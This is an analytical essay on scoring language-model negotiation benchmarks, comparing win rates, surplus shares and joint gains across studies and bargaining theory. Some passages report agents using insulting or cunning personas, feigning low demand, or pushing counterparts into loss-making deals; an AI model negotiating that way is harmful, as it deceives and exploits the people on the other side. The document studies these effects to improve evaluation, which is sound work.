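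A rough calculation suggests that the insults cost the other side nearly half its income and earned the second player's principal nothing, even though the win rate rose sharply. The ordinary second player never did better than an even split, so its average of about $49 means that it closed nearly every game and the pair shared close to $100. The cunning agent got $65 in one published example. If all of its deals had paid that much, its average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its games failed. The first player's average would then have fallen from about $49 to about $26, and the pair's total to about $75.

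The win rate and the payoff both come from one side's point of view, and nothing in the paper suggests that its authors saw a problem with this. Their impact statement, which is meant to address possible effects on society, is generic. It says that the work aims to advance machine learning and that studying negotiation can help make agents "more reliable and useful for human users", but it does not mention the people those users would negotiate with. The paper also does not cite the 2020 agenda, which discusses the same subject and came out more than three years earlier. This is not evidence of bad faith. The authors set out to learn what language models could do, and they described the personas' success as a vulnerability as well as a tactic.

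### The buy-and-sell study of 2025

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (November 2025) used the 40/60 sale and gave both sides personas. Six models played 1,737 rounds as buyer or seller, each with one of seven personas: cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish, cunning, desperate, or a control with no assigned character. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50.

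Buyers won 53.5% of rounds and sellers 41.0%, and the remaining 96 rounds were draws. The average price was 41.35 when the buyer won and 59.53 when the seller won, so a typical winner took nearly all of the surplus. The average when sellers won is suspiciously close to the buyer's limit of 60. Either almost every winning seller got nearly all of the 20 in surplus, or some buyers paid more than the item was worth to them. Win rate counts both kinds of deal as seller wins, even though the second leaves the buyer worse off than no deal.

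The draws are also hard to interpret. Under the study's rules, a draw is either a sale at exactly 50 or a failed negotiation. The average price reported for the 96 draws is exactly 50, so some must have been sales, but the number of failures is unknown.

At most 96 rounds, the draws, could have been lost deals. At least 94.5% of rounds therefore ended in a sale, so lost deals cannot have destroyed much value overall. The aggressive personas were not especially prone to draws. Competitive sellers drew 4% of their rounds, compared with 3% for cooperative sellers and 9% for sellers with no persona. This result is quite unlike that of the cunning GPT-4 in the ultimatum game, and it counts against any general claim that tough agents make deals fail. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the models here were newer and the game was different.

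Toughness did help the side that used it. Competitive sellers won 65% of their rounds at an average price of about 56, while cooperative sellers won 16% at about 44. Competitive and cunning buyers also won more than 60% of the time. In completed sales, these gains came entirely from the other side.

Sellers with a desperate persona won 44% of their rounds, compared with 33% for sellers with no persona, but their average prices were almost identical, at 47.50 and 47.54. So a win rate can mislead even a principal who cares only about money. Jeon and colleagues treat win rates and prices together as evidence of social skill, but in this case only the win rate improved.

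### Which arenas still count wins

At least one large arena still ranked bargaining by wins in November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform. Its ranking covers 39 models and ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each agent has private values for the items, and both get zero if they don't reach an agreement in time.

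This leaves room for integrative bargaining, and Plomecka and colleagues classify the game as not zero-sum. But the ranking scores each game as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the win goes to the agent with the higher payoff, as the design implies, and a failed deal is a draw, the ranking creates the spiteful incentive that Oesterheld warned about. Whether the models act on it probably depends on the objective in their prompts, but a developer training a model to climb this ranking would have a reason to teach it to walk away from deals that give the other agent more.

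The organisers could remove the incentive by giving both sides zero for a failed deal. In the ten-game example, A would then score 4 points and B would score 5. But this change would need a different statistical method, because the current one assumes the two sides' scores in each game add up to 1.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and sets the chance that player i beats player j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The researchers convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of d points means an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In bargaining, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 317 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 274, and the weakest model has 0. The leader's expected score is about 56% against the runner-up and 86% against the weakest model. Bargaining has the narrowest spread of any game in the arena, and the spread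 in chess is more than five times as wide. Bargaining also took the most games relative to its quota before the ranking became clear. The models may bargain about equally well, or the private values and the half points for draws may blur real differences.

Many studies from 2026 use scores other than win rate. Liang and Xu report how often agents agree, how many rounds they take, and how much of the possible surplus they realise before and after the cost of delay. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts language models into a simulated market of shippers and carriers, alongside rule-based and trained negotiators, and reports how often each finds a match and how much profit it makes. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, keep the head-to-head format but rank models by the size of their payoffs. A public leaderboard may also use a rating, which can summarise either wins or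 payoffs, without showing which. The IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026), a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, ranks each entrant by the rating of its best agent.

### The case for counting wins

One argument for win rates is that they remain useful as models improve. Models eventually answer nearly every question on a fixed test, sometimes because the questions have leaked into their training data, and their scores then no longer separate good models from better ones. In an arena, the opponents improve too. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* makes this argument for games in general, where new environments can keep raising the difficulty.

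The two sale studies offer some support for the idea that the test gets harder as the competing models improve. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, GPT-4, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, was the best buyer at the time, paying an average of 41. In Jeon and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo paid an average of 52, the worst price of the six buyers. The personas make this a loose comparison.

The same property hides changes that affect every model. If all the models learned to hold out longer and twice as many deals failed, the average score under the half-point rule would still be 50%, and the ranking might not change. If they all learned to close every deal at an even split, no game would have a winner and the win rate would stop working, even though no surplus was being lost.

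Wins are also easy to verify, but so are payoffs. A program can compare a price with 50 without a human judge, as in the arena of Bergemann and colleagues. To name a winner, though, the program must know what both sides got, so it can compute the pair's total from the same log. Easy verification is therefore a good reason to use games with computable outcomes, but not a reason to prefer wins to payoffs.

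The best argument for win rate is that it allows comparison across games. Average payoffs from a $100 split and a $10 million contract cannot sensibly be combined, because the contract would swamp the split, and chess has no payoff beyond the result. Plomecka and colleagues need a common scale for ten games this different, and wins provide one. A benchmark devoted to negotiation needs win rate less, because it can divide each payoff by the available surplus.

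## Share of the surplus, and deals lost by holding out

Surplus share measures the size of an agent's advantage, which a win rate does not. In the 40/60 sale, the buyer's share at price p is (60 − p)/20, so a price of 45 gives the buyer 75%. But only completed deals have a price, so an average over them leaves out every sale an agent lost by asking for too much.

### Deal rate, surplus and share

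Average payoff counts a lost deal as zero. Over many negotiations with the same surplus, it equals

deal rate × surplus × share in completed deals

and the joint gain is the deal rate times the surplus. Here are three buyer's agents in the 40/60 sale:

| | Hard bargainer | Even splitter | Hard bargainer who closes slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 60% | 95% | 65% |
| Share in completed deals | 75% | 50% | 75% |
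| Own gain | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| Joint gain | 12 | 19 | 13 |

The hard bargainer's share of the surplus is 25 points higher than the even splitter's, but its payoff is slightly lower because it fails to reach a deal in two of every five negotiations. If its deal rate rose to 65%, it would have the highest payoff of the three, although it and its partner would still earn 6 less in total than the even splitter and its partner.

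An agent that raises its share of the surplus from half to three quarters gains 1.5 times as much per deal, so it comes out ahead as long as it keeps more than two thirds of its deals. If it starts with a 95% deal rate, that rate can fall to just over 63% before its principal loses anything. By then a third of the joint gain has gone, and the counterpart has borne the whole loss. Training an agent on its own payoff therefore gives it a reason to avoid losing deals, but a weaker one than training it on the joint gain would.

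### Why a better price can cost a deal

The price cut from 50 to 41 was a pure transfer because the deal went through either way. That is safe to assume only if the buyer knows the seller's limit. Suppose instead that the buyer, who values the item at 60, knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 60. A deal is always possible. The buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer:

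| Offer | Chance the seller accepts | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 75% | 7.5 | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| 40 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 | 25% | 7.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

The buyer does best by offering 40, which earns the buyer 2.50 more than an offer of 50 would and leaves the seller 6.25 worse off. A quarter of the possible gain is lost, even though nobody has lied or threatened anyone and each offer is reasonable.

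In a longer negotiation, the buyer could raise the offer after a refusal, so sellers would have a reason to refuse at first, whatever the item's cost to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can ensure that an item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. Their theorem applies when the buyer and seller each know their own value for the item but have only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so it is not certain in advance that a deal is worth making. The theorem also assumes that both parties act in their own interest, that neither will take part at an expected loss, and that no outsider puts in money.

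The proof first shows that any procedure has an equivalent in which both parties privately report their values to a go-between, who then decides on the trade and the payment. The procedure must make honest reporting worthwhile, but a buyer will understate its value if a higher report means a higher price. To prevent this while still making every worthwhile trade, the go-between can charge the buyer only the seller's reported value, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. The same reasoning gives the seller the entire surplus too, so the two traders together must receive twice the surplus that the trade creates. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected surplus is 1/6 and the traders must receive 2/6, so the outsider must add at least 1/6.

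The theorem does not apply if the ranges of possible costs and values don't overlap. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is at most 50 and the buyer's value is at least 50, a fixed price of 50 captures every gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception with overlapping ranges, where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 captures every gain there too.

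### Splitting the difference

The size of the loss depends on the procedure and on the spread of values. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out the case where buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the item.

Suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are both uniform from 0 to 1. In equilibrium the seller asks 1/4 + 2c/3 and the buyer bids 1/12 + 2v/3. We can check the buyer's rule by taking the seller's as given, which makes asking prices uniform from 1/4 to 11/12. A bid of b then succeeds with probability (b − 1/4)/(2/3), and the average price when it succeeds is (3b + 1/4)/4. The buyer's expected gain is that probability times the difference between v and the average price. Setting its derivative with respect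 to b to zero gives b = 1/12 + 2v/3.

The parties trade only if the buyer's bid, 1/12 + 2v/3, is at least the seller's ask, 1/4 + 2c/3, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4. They therefore miss every deal worth less than a quarter of the range. For example, if the range runs from 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 40 asks about 51.70 and a buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48.30, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20.

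The gap d = v − c has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1. The gains available are the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, and the gains realised are the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The share realised is therefore 27/32, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any bargaining game does better for this spread of values. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) calculates that a fixed price of 1/2, which each side can take or leave, realises 75% of the gains and gives neither side a reason to misstate its value.

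The agents in this equilibrium close only 9/16 (about 56%) of the deals that would benefit both sides, but they lose just 16% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss have a small surplus. A benchmark that counted deals would make them look much worse than one that measured gains. Multiplying deal rate, surplus and share can mislead when the surplus varies, since an agent may miss mostly small-surplus deals or mostly large-surplus ones.

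The same game shows what one side's toughness does to the total. With values from 0 to 100, the average gains per encounter, including encounters with no possible deal, are as follows:

| | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit their true values | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Seller submits true cost, buyer bids for maximum gain | 11.1 | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| Both play the equilibrium | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 |

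A buyer who shades its bids against an honest seller gains 2.8, and the seller loses 4.6. When the seller learns to do the same, the split returns to even, but each gets about 16% less than if neither had shaded. Dafoe and colleagues expected mutual gains in coercive skill to cancel out. Shading a bid is not coercion, but the same reasoning would predict that mutual shading cancels out too. Here the effects on the shares do cancel out, but the total surplus still falls.

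These results assume rational players, and language models may not behave like them. An agent disposed to state its limit honestly could help its pair beat the 84%, but its counterpart might exploit it. There is some evidence that models shade their offers with little prompting. In the workshop paper *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng et al. (2024) found that lightly prompted models qualitatively matched the theoretical predictions.

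Many arenas are designed so that a deal is always possible. *Used Car Salesbots?* uses a multi-round version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, but sets the limits so that the seller's is never above the buyer's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 suits every possible pair. The five models closed between 97.5% and 100% of their deals. High rates in such a test suggest that the models are competent, but are little help in predicting how many deals the same models would lose if they could not be sure that one was possible.

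### Buyers and sellers at Amazon's prices

In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) built one of the earliest tests to score shares of the surplus across many products. They collected 930 popular Amazon products in 18 categories from a price-tracking website. They used a product's lowest recorded price as the seller's cost and its highest as the list price, and set the buyer's budget at 80% of the list price. For about 5% of the products, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, so the right outcome was no deal. Both agents saw the list price, and neither saw the other's limit. Fourteen models played each role, always against ChatGPT, which was then a version of GPT-3.5.

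The score is normalised profit. For a budget B, a cost C and a deal price D, the buyer scores (B − D)/|B − C| and the seller scores (D − C)/|B − C|. Both score 0 if there is no deal. When the budget exceeds the cost, each side's score is its share of the surplus, so the two scores in a deal add up to 1. When the cost exceeds the budget, the scores in a deal add up to −1. The pair's total over all products therefore equals the number of worthwhile deals minus the number of harmful ones. Xia and colleagues state this identity but rank models by the sum of one side's scores.

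Every model lost money as a buyer. GPT-4 did best, with a total of −34, and closed 38% of the possible deals. Qwen-7B did worst, with −753, and closed 62%, so a high deal rate partly reflected bad deals. Thirteen of the fourteen models made money as sellers. As a seller, GPT-4 closed 99% of the possible deals and took an average of about 132% of the surplus. In the 40/60 sale, that means a price of about 66, which is over the buyer's budget, even though the prompt told buyers never to exceed their budgets.

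Xia and colleagues trace much of the gap to opening bids. The buyers opened at 81% to 100% of their budget on average. In one published example, a buyer with $32 to spend opened at $30, so it could gain at most $2. Some of the weaker models were confused, and Qwen-7B mistook itself for the seller in 99% of its conversations as a buyer.

In NegotiationArena, by contrast, GPT-4 was a strong buyer. The list price may explain part of the difference, because it gave the sellers a public figure to argue from that was a quarter above the buyer's budget. The 40/60 sale in NegotiationArena had no list price. If this explanation is right, a model's share as a buyer depends on the arena's design as well as the model's skill, and comparing shares across arenas is risky.

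To help the buyers, Xia and colleagues took the price decision away from the language model. In their method, OG-Narrator, a short program sets each offer and the model only writes the accompanying message. In turn t of T, the offer is

(0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × budget

With a budget of 60, the offers rise in a straight line from about 30 to 60, and the program accepts the seller's price once it is at or below the next planned offer. Xia and colleagues report that the buyers' deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%. Even Phi-2, a small model not trained for conversation, became a profitable buyer.

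Much of the buyer's profit with the program came from the seller's losses, as the results for one of the models, Yi-34B, show. On its own, Yi-34B made 243 worthwhile deals and 5 harmful ones, for a joint total of 238, of which the buyer had −130 and the seller 368. With the program, the joint total roughly tripled to 733, but the buyer had 1,650 and the seller about −917, because ChatGPT, the seller, often sold below cost. A seller that checked its costs would have refused those sales, so a buyer should not expect such profits outside the test.

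This is evidence that improving one side's bargaining can change the total surplus. But the extra deals came from a program that conceded on a fixed timetable and would pay its full budget at the end, which is the opposite of holding out. The program also prevented overspending.

Using a budget as the buyer's limit can also understate the loss from a failed deal. A buyer with 60 to spend may value the item at 90, and then a failed purchase loses the buyer much more than the 20 recorded in the score. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) criticises profit-only scores on similar grounds and proposes a metric that covers both profit and the buyer's interest in acquiring the item. Scaling every product to the same surplus can mislead too, because a missed gain of $1 counts as much as a missed gain of $1,000, and overpaying by $2 on a product with a margin of $1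 scores −2.

### Looking beyond the deal rate

By 2026 the stronger models were closing nearly every possible deal in the common tests, so the deal rate no longer separated them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, designed TERMS-Bench to find what still distinguished the models. Each of 13 models negotiated over a single price 1,800 times, half as buyer and half as seller. The counterpart was a program with a private limit, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Those settings, the history of the talks and some randomness determined its offers, and a language model only put them into words. Every model faced the same 1,800 situations, so differences in score come from the models. In a third of the situations no deal was possible.

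The main score, surplus efficiency, is the deal rate in negotiations where a deal was possible, multiplied by the average share of the surplus in the deals closed. The table also applies each result to the surplus of 20 in the 40/60 sale, but these figures are only a rough guide because the surplus varied in the test.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Surplus efficiency | Own gain out of 20 | Joint gain out of 20 |
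|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.694 | 13.9 | 19.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 0.686 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0.606 | 12.1 | 19.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.522 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.189 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0.387 | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 29.6% | 0.273 | 5.5 | 18.4 |

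GLM-5.1 took the largest share per deal but lost enough deals to fall behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the combined score, as it should on a measure of payoff. Among the models near the top of the deal rate, however, the ranking depends almost entirely on how they divide the surplus. A principal who replaces Doubao with Claude Opus 4.6 earns about 3.4 more out of 20, and the counterpart loses slightly more than that. Zhang and colleagues head this finding "High deal rate hides what matters", which is true for a principal. But in a negotiation over one price, joint welfare depends mostly on the deal rate, and by that standard all but one of the models were already close to the maximum.

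Holding out did not earn a larger share in this test. Three simple programs moved 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The 1% program had the lowest deal rate and the lowest share of the three. GPT-4o-mini did worse than all of them.

The remaining measures show why an agent falls short. The researchers know exactly how the counterpart works, so they can compute the best available strategy and measure the gap between it and a model's performance. They can also give the model information and see how much of the gap closes. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct odds for the counterpart's hidden settings closed only 1% of the gap, while telling it the actual settings more than closed it. GPT-4o-mini remained far behind even when it knew the settings, so its problem was deciding what to do. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for eleven of the models with prices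 from Xia and colleagues' Amazon data, and the ranking stayed much the same.

This makes TERMS-Bench a better instrument than a single average, but it is still used to explain one side's gain. In a third of the negotiations, TERMS-Bench makes the counterpart more urgent because this "directly probes exploitation of counterpart time pressure". An agent that notices a hurried counterpart and settles quickly on fair terms scores lower than one that notices and presses for more. The logs already contain everything needed to compute the joint gain, as they do in the arenas that count wins.

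### Value lost without losing the deal

Liang and Xu measured lost value against a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy against the other's and revises its beliefs consistently with the offers it sees. In their supply chain, a seller who produces each unit for 30 bargains with a buyer who resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Each offer names a quantity and a total payment, so the agents can shrink the surplus by agreeing on the wrong quantity or by failing to agree.

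The nine models fell into three tiers, with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in every tier. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were OpenAI's entries in the top and bottom tiers. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself:

| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
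| Bottom tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Better models created more value but took longer to do so, and their advantage disappeared once each round of delay was penalised. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, realised 98.7% of the possible surplus before the delay penalty but only 50.8% after it, the lowest post-penalty share of the nine models.

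The importance of the last column depends on how much value a deal loses with each round of bargaining. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu present the discounted figures as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. The losses could be real if a manager has to approve every counteroffer, or if goods spoil while the agents negotiate.

Excluding the cost of delay, the shortfall of 4.6 percentage points has three parts. Failed deals account for 1.1 points, and deals that lost money for one side account for about 0.6. The remaining 2.9 come from deals that both sides were right to accept but that had poor terms. In this setting, holding out until a deal collapsed was a minor source of waste. Some of the waste may come from efforts to claim a larger share. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend its demand is low, because the seller will then ask for less,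 but the pretence requires ordering less than would be best. High-demand buyers did order about 7% too little. The models' reasoning contained such pretence more often when demand was high (13.8% of turns) than when it was low (1.3%). Liang and Xu caution that the low quantities alone do not prove that pretence was the cause.

A separate experiment paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, it held out for 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did in that role, and the buyer's share was 35% instead of 52%. All the mixed pairs reached a deal, and they realised as much of the surplus as pairs of identical models. Apart from the delay, the better bargainer's extra share came out of the other side's share. This is evidence that what raises one side's gain need not raise the total. The theory of private values would suggest that the total falls, which did not happen here.

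The differences between tiers are averages, and individual negotiations vary widely. The experiment's design explains only about 7% of the variation in efficiency. Model tier accounts for 66% of that explained part, or roughly 5% of the total variation. The design explains about 15% of the variation in how the surplus is divided, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that part to patience, or roughly 14% of the total.

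### Deals worse than no deal

A share score reveals one failure that a joint score misses. If the buyer in the 40/60 sale pays 65, the joint gain is still 20, as it is at a price of 50, but the buyer's share is −25%, so the buyer's principal would have been better off without an agent.

The failure was common among the buyers in Xia and colleagues' earlier study, and Liang and Xu found it more recently in weak models. In their main experiment, at least one side accepted a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. These were the only two models in the study that did not reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same tier but did reason this way, had a rate of 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. The prompts told every agent to reject such terms. For weaker models, Liang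 and Xu recommend that a program verify the profit before a contract takes effect.

The stronger models in TERMS-Bench almost never needed that protection. When no mutually beneficial deal was possible, twelve of the thirteen made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 0.17% of cases. The case for using share scores as a safety check is therefore strongest for small, cheap models, which firms may choose for thousands of minor contracts.

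Average share is a poor measure for this check, though. An agent that takes 75% of the surplus in nine deals and loses an amount equal to the whole surplus in a tenth averages 57.5%, more than an agent that splits every deal evenly. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which tests sellers facing several buyers, reports a real example. Llama 3.3 70B extracted more of the surplus than an untrained version of Qwen3-30B (16% against 5%), but it sold below cost more often (35.9% of cases against 14.8%) and earned a lower overall reward. Liang and Xu count loss-making deals separately and exclude them from their analysis of shares, arguing that a share has no clear meaning there.

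The same mistake raises the other agent's score. At a price of 65, the buyer's share is −25% and the seller's is 125%. GPT-4 ranked first among sellers in Xia and colleagues' tests partly by getting buyers to exceed their budgets. TERMS-Bench prevents this because its simulated counterpart never accepts a price beyond its own limit. An arena that pairs two language models could get a similar effect by reporting loss-making deals for both sides and capping the winner's share at 100%.

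## Scoring joint gains

When a negotiation covers several issues, two agents can reach a deal every time and still miss much of the possible joint gain. Win rates and surplus shares don't measure this loss, because they only compare the two sides with each other.

### A trade over two issues

Suppose A and B have to divide two issues, X and Y. All of X is worth 80 to A and 20 to B, and all of Y is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. If they halve both issues, each gets 40 from one and 10 from the other, for a score of 50. If A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, each gets 80. Their combined score rises from 100 to 160 because each side gives up what it values less.

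More generally, if A gets a fraction x of X and a fraction y of Y, then A gains 80x + 20y and B gains 20(1 − x) + 80(1 − y). The total is 100 + 60(x − y), so it depends only on x − y. Any deal that gives A the same fraction of both issues has a total of 100, whether that fraction is a half or the whole.

The trade is hard for either side to find alone, because each knows only its own values and an even split doesn't show that a better deal exists. Integrative bargaining therefore requires someone to reveal which issue matters more to them. A tough bargainer has reason to hide this, because a counterpart who learns how much B wants Y can demand a large concession in return.

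Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, gave two small open models almost the same problem. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent's values were reversed. The best division has a combined value of 400, and halving both goods yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the models talked freely, their completed deals averaged 75% and 76%. When they had to make offers in a fixed format, the averages were 76% and 84%. In one negotiation the agents settled on 57 units of one good and 43 of the other, which is close to halving both. Each average comes from only about 30 negotiations, and these models are far weaker than the best of 2026, but the even split is a natural place for an agent to stop.

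### Three scores that detect the trade

The simplest score is the joint payoff, the sum of both sides' gains. Researchers often divide it by the largest possible sum and call the result efficiency. Splitting both issues evenly has an efficiency of 100/160, or 62.5%.

Another score is the distance from the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient deals. In the example, these are the deals in which A has all of X or B has all of Y. One way to measure the distance is by how much more A could get without making B worse off.

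The third score is the product of the gains, as in Nash's solution, which also rewards an even division.

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Joint payoff | Extra A could get at no cost to B | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 37.5 | 2,500 |
| A takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes X and half of Y | 90 | 40 | 130 | 0 | 3,600 |
| A takes X, B takes Y | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 | 6,400 |

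The second deal, in which A takes everything, scores differently on joint payoff and Pareto efficiency. Its joint payoff is no higher than that of splitting everything in half, but it is on the Pareto frontier because any change that helps B hurts A.

The first two scores agree once the parties can also pay each other. Both would then gain if A sold Y to B for any price between 20 and 80, so only deals with a total of 160 are efficient. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Its agents negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery speed or lease length. The price is a transfer and cancels out of the total, so only the other terms can create value.

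AgenticPay's main score is based on the product of the two sides' gains. It divides each gain by the largest possible total and multiplies the product by 4, so that an even split of the maximum gives 1. This quality term adds up to 80 points, and reaching a valid deal adds another 20. The whole score shrinks by 1% for each round after the first. In the example, an immediate trade would score 100 and halving both issues would score about 51.

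### Landlords and tenants in 2024

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) were among the first to score language models on both individual and combined payoffs. They cite the 2020 agenda's argument against relying on games of pure conflict. They also observe that an agent that fails to cooperate may beat its opponent without getting as much as it could from the game.

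In their rental game, one agent represents a landlord and the other a tenant, and each has a private payoff table. The monthly rent can be anywhere from $500 to $1,500, in steps of $100. Each step up is worth one more point to the landlord and one less to the tenant, so rent is a distributive issue. The lease can last from 6 to 36 months, and both sides earn more points for a longer one. Davidson and colleagues call such an issue compatible, and the agents only have to notice that they want the same thing. Some games mix the two kinds of issue. In integrative games the sides also give the issues different weights, as A and B do with X and Y, so they can gain by trading.

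The agents must settle every issue within ten rounds, or both get zero. On each turn, an agent writes a private note listing the terms it would accept, then a public message, each limited to 64 words. Every model plays both roles and both starting positions. Davidson and colleagues count an agreement when the two private notes list the same terms, even if the agents never announce it.

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. If each side's weights add up to 1 and all the issues are distributive, the highest payoff both sides can get at once is half the sum of the larger weight on each issue. For example, if one side's weights on two issues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the other side's are 0.2 and 0.8, that payoff is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. If both sides have identical weights, it is 0.5.

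The models dated from 2023 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the self-play results are history:

| Model | One compatible issue: agreement rate | Payoff in agreed deals | Two issues to trade: agreement rate | Payoff in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.52 |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 46% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Command (Cohere) | 60% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.56 |
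| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.53 |

When GPT-4 reached a deal on a compatible issue, it nearly always found the best one. No model gained much from the chance to trade, since payoffs of 0.52 to 0.56 are barely above the 0.5 that two agents get by splitting everything evenly.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that cooperative bargaining was the hardest task for the models. Their figures suggest that the models had more trouble with the terms of a deal than with reaching one. In cross-play over two issues, they reached agreement about as often in games with room for joint gains (33% to 46%) as in purely competitive ones (31% to 48%), but they did not take advantage of the possible joint gains.

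Cross-play also changed the order of the models. GPT-3.5 led in most categories, while GPT-4 was near the bottom in many. In two-issue cooperative games, GPT-4 had the best payoff per completed deal, 0.62 against 0.61 for GPT-3.5, but it reached agreement in only 33% of games, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5. Averaged over all games, including those without a deal, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.26. GPT-4 did poorly partly because, when it could not see how many rounds remained, it moved towards the midpoint in ever smaller steps. Displaying the round number raised its agreement rate by almost 50%. Claude 2 had the highest agreement rate in self-play, 61%, but reached only 50% against other models.

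The evidence is thin, with about 25 runs per model in each setting and about 15 for GPT-4, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Davidson and colleagues also warn that malicious users could use their framework to select only for negotiating ability. Reporting a combined payoff does not stop a developer from training on the individual payoff.

### Diplomacy without a winner

A joint score is useful only in a game where joint gains exist. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of the board game Diplomacy to create such gains. Clifton was one of the supervisors, and the paper is explicitly a contribution to the 2020 agenda.

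In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players control European powers, exchange private messages and move military units to capture supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins. Players form alliances, but because only one can win, these seldom last and skilled players spend much effort on deceit. The total payoff is constant, so any measure of joint welfare gives every game the same score.

Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules. After each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, so a country with five centres and two units earns three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years. No player is declared the winner, and each tries to collect as many points as possible. Disarming earns a country more points each year but leaves its centres open to attack.

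Welfare Diplomacy is meant to be a game in which skilled play depends more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal, and the paper describes this as a way to get differential progress. It proves that, on a simplified map with at least six players, there are stable outcomes in which everybody disarms, and that disarming earlier is better for everyone. These outcomes are stable because the other players can punish anyone who rearms. Even in a game designed for cooperation, the best result depends on a credible threat, which fits the 2020 agenda's warning that cooperation often depends on coercion.

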